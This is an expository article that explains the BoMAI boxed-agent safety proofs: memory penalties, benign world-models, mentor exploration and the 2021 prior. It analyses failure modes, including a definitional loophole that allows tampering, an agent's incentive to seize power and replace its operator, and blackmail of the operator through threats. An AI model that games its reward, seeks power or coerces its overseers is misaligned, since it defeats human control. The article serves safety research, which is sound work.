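A small model can still be unsafe, so the paper adds the Space Requirements Assumption, which relies on two definitions. A world-model is benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The number the operator types is such a feature, unlike the number in memory a year later. A world-model is $\varepsilon$-accurate after episode $i$ if its probabilities for the entire future, under the policy in use, are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones in total variation, the largest difference for any event.

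The assumption is that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every $\varepsilon$-accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than $\mu$. The rationale is that an accurate model has to represent the room anyway, so also representing part of the outside world takes extra cells.

The safety theorem then follows quickly. Hutter had proved in 2009 that a MAP model eventually becomes $\varepsilon$-accurate with probability 1. If it were not benign after that, the assumption would require it to use more memory than $\mu$, but by Lemma 1 it probably does not. Hence

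$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\Pr\big[\exists\,i_0\;\forall\,i>i_0:\;\hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big]=1.$$

This result is slightly weaker than the May 2019 theorem, in which the probability was exactly 1 for any $\beta$ below some threshold. Here the probability only approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe.

Read literally, the definition of benign has a loophole. A feature can be any function of the state of the world, including one that takes the agent's messages from the computer's log and computes the number that the memory would hold a year later. This feature depends only on what is in the room, so a memory model that matches it would count as benign. But an agent that maximised this feature would still choose messages that lead to tampering. The designers clearly had more natural features in mind, but the theorem needs a condition that excludes unnatural ones.

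### Ten agents from a leaderboard

The designers tested a simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used results from a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning tasks. For each task, they picked the agent with the smallest network among the neural-network agents that scored above the median. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels. They used the width of the network's largest hidden layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables in the task's state as a proxy for the size of the environment.

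| Task | State variables | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width rises with task size, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. But the last two tasks have the same number of variables and differ fourfold in width, so difficulty matters as well. People also tend to choose network sizes by habit, and nobody had tried to make these networks as small as possible. Most importantly, the networks choose actions or estimate their value rather than predict percepts, so they are not world-models in BoMAI's sense.

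The assumption is about two accurate models of the same room, one of which also represents something outside it. Comparing a pendulum with a walking robot provides almost no evidence about this assumption. The designers don't claim to have settled the matter. They suggest comparing two environments, one of which strictly contains the other, but had found no data of that kind.

### Learning from a mentor

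BoMAI's guarantees about learning do not depend on the charge for memory. They require only that the prior have finite entropy and give positive weight to the true environment $\mu$ and to the mentor's true policy $\pi^h$. (The mentor is the human explorer of the earlier versions.) Let $IG$ be the expected information gain from an episode that the mentor controls, meaning how far the agent expects its beliefs about the world and the mentor to move. The agent hands over the episode with probability

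$$p_{exp} = \min\{1,\;\eta\, IG\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designers set.

The probability of exploring, $p_{exp}$, is at most proportional to the information the agent expects to gain by exploring, and the agent gains that information only if it explores. Its expected information gain per episode is therefore at least proportional to $p_{exp}^2$. The total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's prior, so the expected sum of $p_{exp}^2$ over all episodes is finite, and $p_{exp}$ goes to zero.

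The mentor may still be needed indefinitely. If $p_{exp}$ falls as $i^{-0.6}$, for example, its squares have a finite sum, but the mentor handles about 630 of the first million episodes and infinitely many in all. The designers suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, or that people could dismiss the mentor once satisfied with the agent's performance.

Next, the paper proves that the MAP model's predictions converge to the truth both for the agent's own policy and for the mentor's. The second result is the less obvious one, since the mentor acts more and more rarely. If the MAP model is wrong by at least $\varepsilon$ about some outcome of the mentor's policy, the agent must expect to learn something by handing over, and

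$$p_{exp} \ge \min\left\{1,\;\tfrac12\,\eta\, z^3\,\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\big)^2\right\},$$

where $z$ is the lowest posterior weight that the true environment and the mentor's true policy ever have together. Since $p_{exp}$ goes to zero, the error must too. The bound is very loose, however. With $\eta = 1$, $z = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would allow the agent to keep making a 10% error while calling on the mentor about once in eight billion episodes. The agent does not know $z$ either, so it cannot use the bound to check itself.

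The main result on intelligence follows from the two convergence results. The agent picks the policy with the highest value under its MAP model, so its policy's estimated value is at least that of the mentor's policy. Both estimates converge to the true values, so in the limit the agent's expected reward per episode is at least what the mentor's would be from the same point.

This standard is lower than the ones BayesExp and similar agents aim for, but it is safer to pursue. If the mentor never pulls the lever, BoMAI may never learn that pulling it gives a reward of 1 forever. But it also never has to step off a cliff to learn what happens, unless the mentor does. BoMAI's designers speculate that it will do far better than its mentor because it draws every possible conclusion from its observations.

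### The 2021 version and later discussion

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* fills in the part of the prior that the 2020 paper had left open. For a machine with $S$ states, the weight is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta^{\,L+\log_2 S}}{S^2 N_S},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states. The state count is back, with equal shares for machines of the same size as in May 2019. The paper also proves that this prior has finite entropy.

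The term $\log_2 S$ fixes a weakness in the 2020 prior. A machine with $2^b$ states can remember $b$ bits without using any tape. In the 2020 prior, $\beta$ did not penalize this memory, so a harmful model could have represented the outside world in its states and used hardly any cells. With description-length weights for the machines, such a model could even have had a high prior weight, because a short program can describe a machine with an enormous number of states. The new formula counts each doubling of the number of states as one more cell.

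After the repair, a machine with 1,001 states counts as using only 0.0014 cells more than a machine with 1,000. To exclude machines so close in size, the proof of the lemma requires a penalty per cell at least several hundred times as large.

The 2021 paper also describes two variants meant to produce correct answers, not merely convincing ones. In the first, two agents in the same sealed room argue for opposite answers to a question. The operator decides who wins, and both lose if the door opens early. In the second there are no rewards. The operator reads the agent's messages and then states a probability for some future event, and the agent tries to make that probability as accurate as possible. The agent treats the record of how events turned out as something its actions cannot influence, so it has no reason to rig the outcomes. The paper notes that without the sealed room, the agent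 would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

Both versions discuss whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside. They argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing there. This argument works against an open threat, but less well if the operator does not realise that a message is having an effect.

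Speed priors have since come up in discussions of how to train AI systems with acceptable goals. The online post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers the argument that evolution put brains under something like a speed prior, because their serial computation is slow. Training under a similar prior might then lead to goals like ours. The post counters that human values also depend on a great deal of genetic and cultural information, so the right goals could still be rare among those the training might find.

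### The first episodes

Part of the safety argument holds from the first episode. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ratio in the proof of Lemma 1 *ever* reaches $c$ is also at most $1/c$, so with a severe enough penalty, a model larger than $\mu$ will probably never be the MAP model.

The Space Requirements Assumption does not cover small models that are still inaccurate, and the theorem does not bound how long the MAP model takes to become accurate. Until it is accurate, neither paper rules out a small, wrong model whose rewards depend on the outside world. Such a model could represent that world very crudely, in far fewer cells than an accurate model of the room needs. The designers' informal answer is still that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its reward.

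Known convergence rates don't help, because Poland and Hutter's bound on the total squared error of a MAP predictor is of order $1/w(\mu)$. With a penalty of 21 bits per cell on $10^{15}$ cells, that is about $2^{2\times10^{16}}$.

The mentor protects only the episodes that the agent hands over, and under a severe charge the agent may hand over fewer of them early on. With the 2021 prior, such a charge puts almost all the weight on one-state machines with the shortest tapes, so the agent begins nearly certain that the world is simple and expects to learn little about it from anyone. Its early requests for the mentor would come mainly from uncertainty about the mentor's policy.
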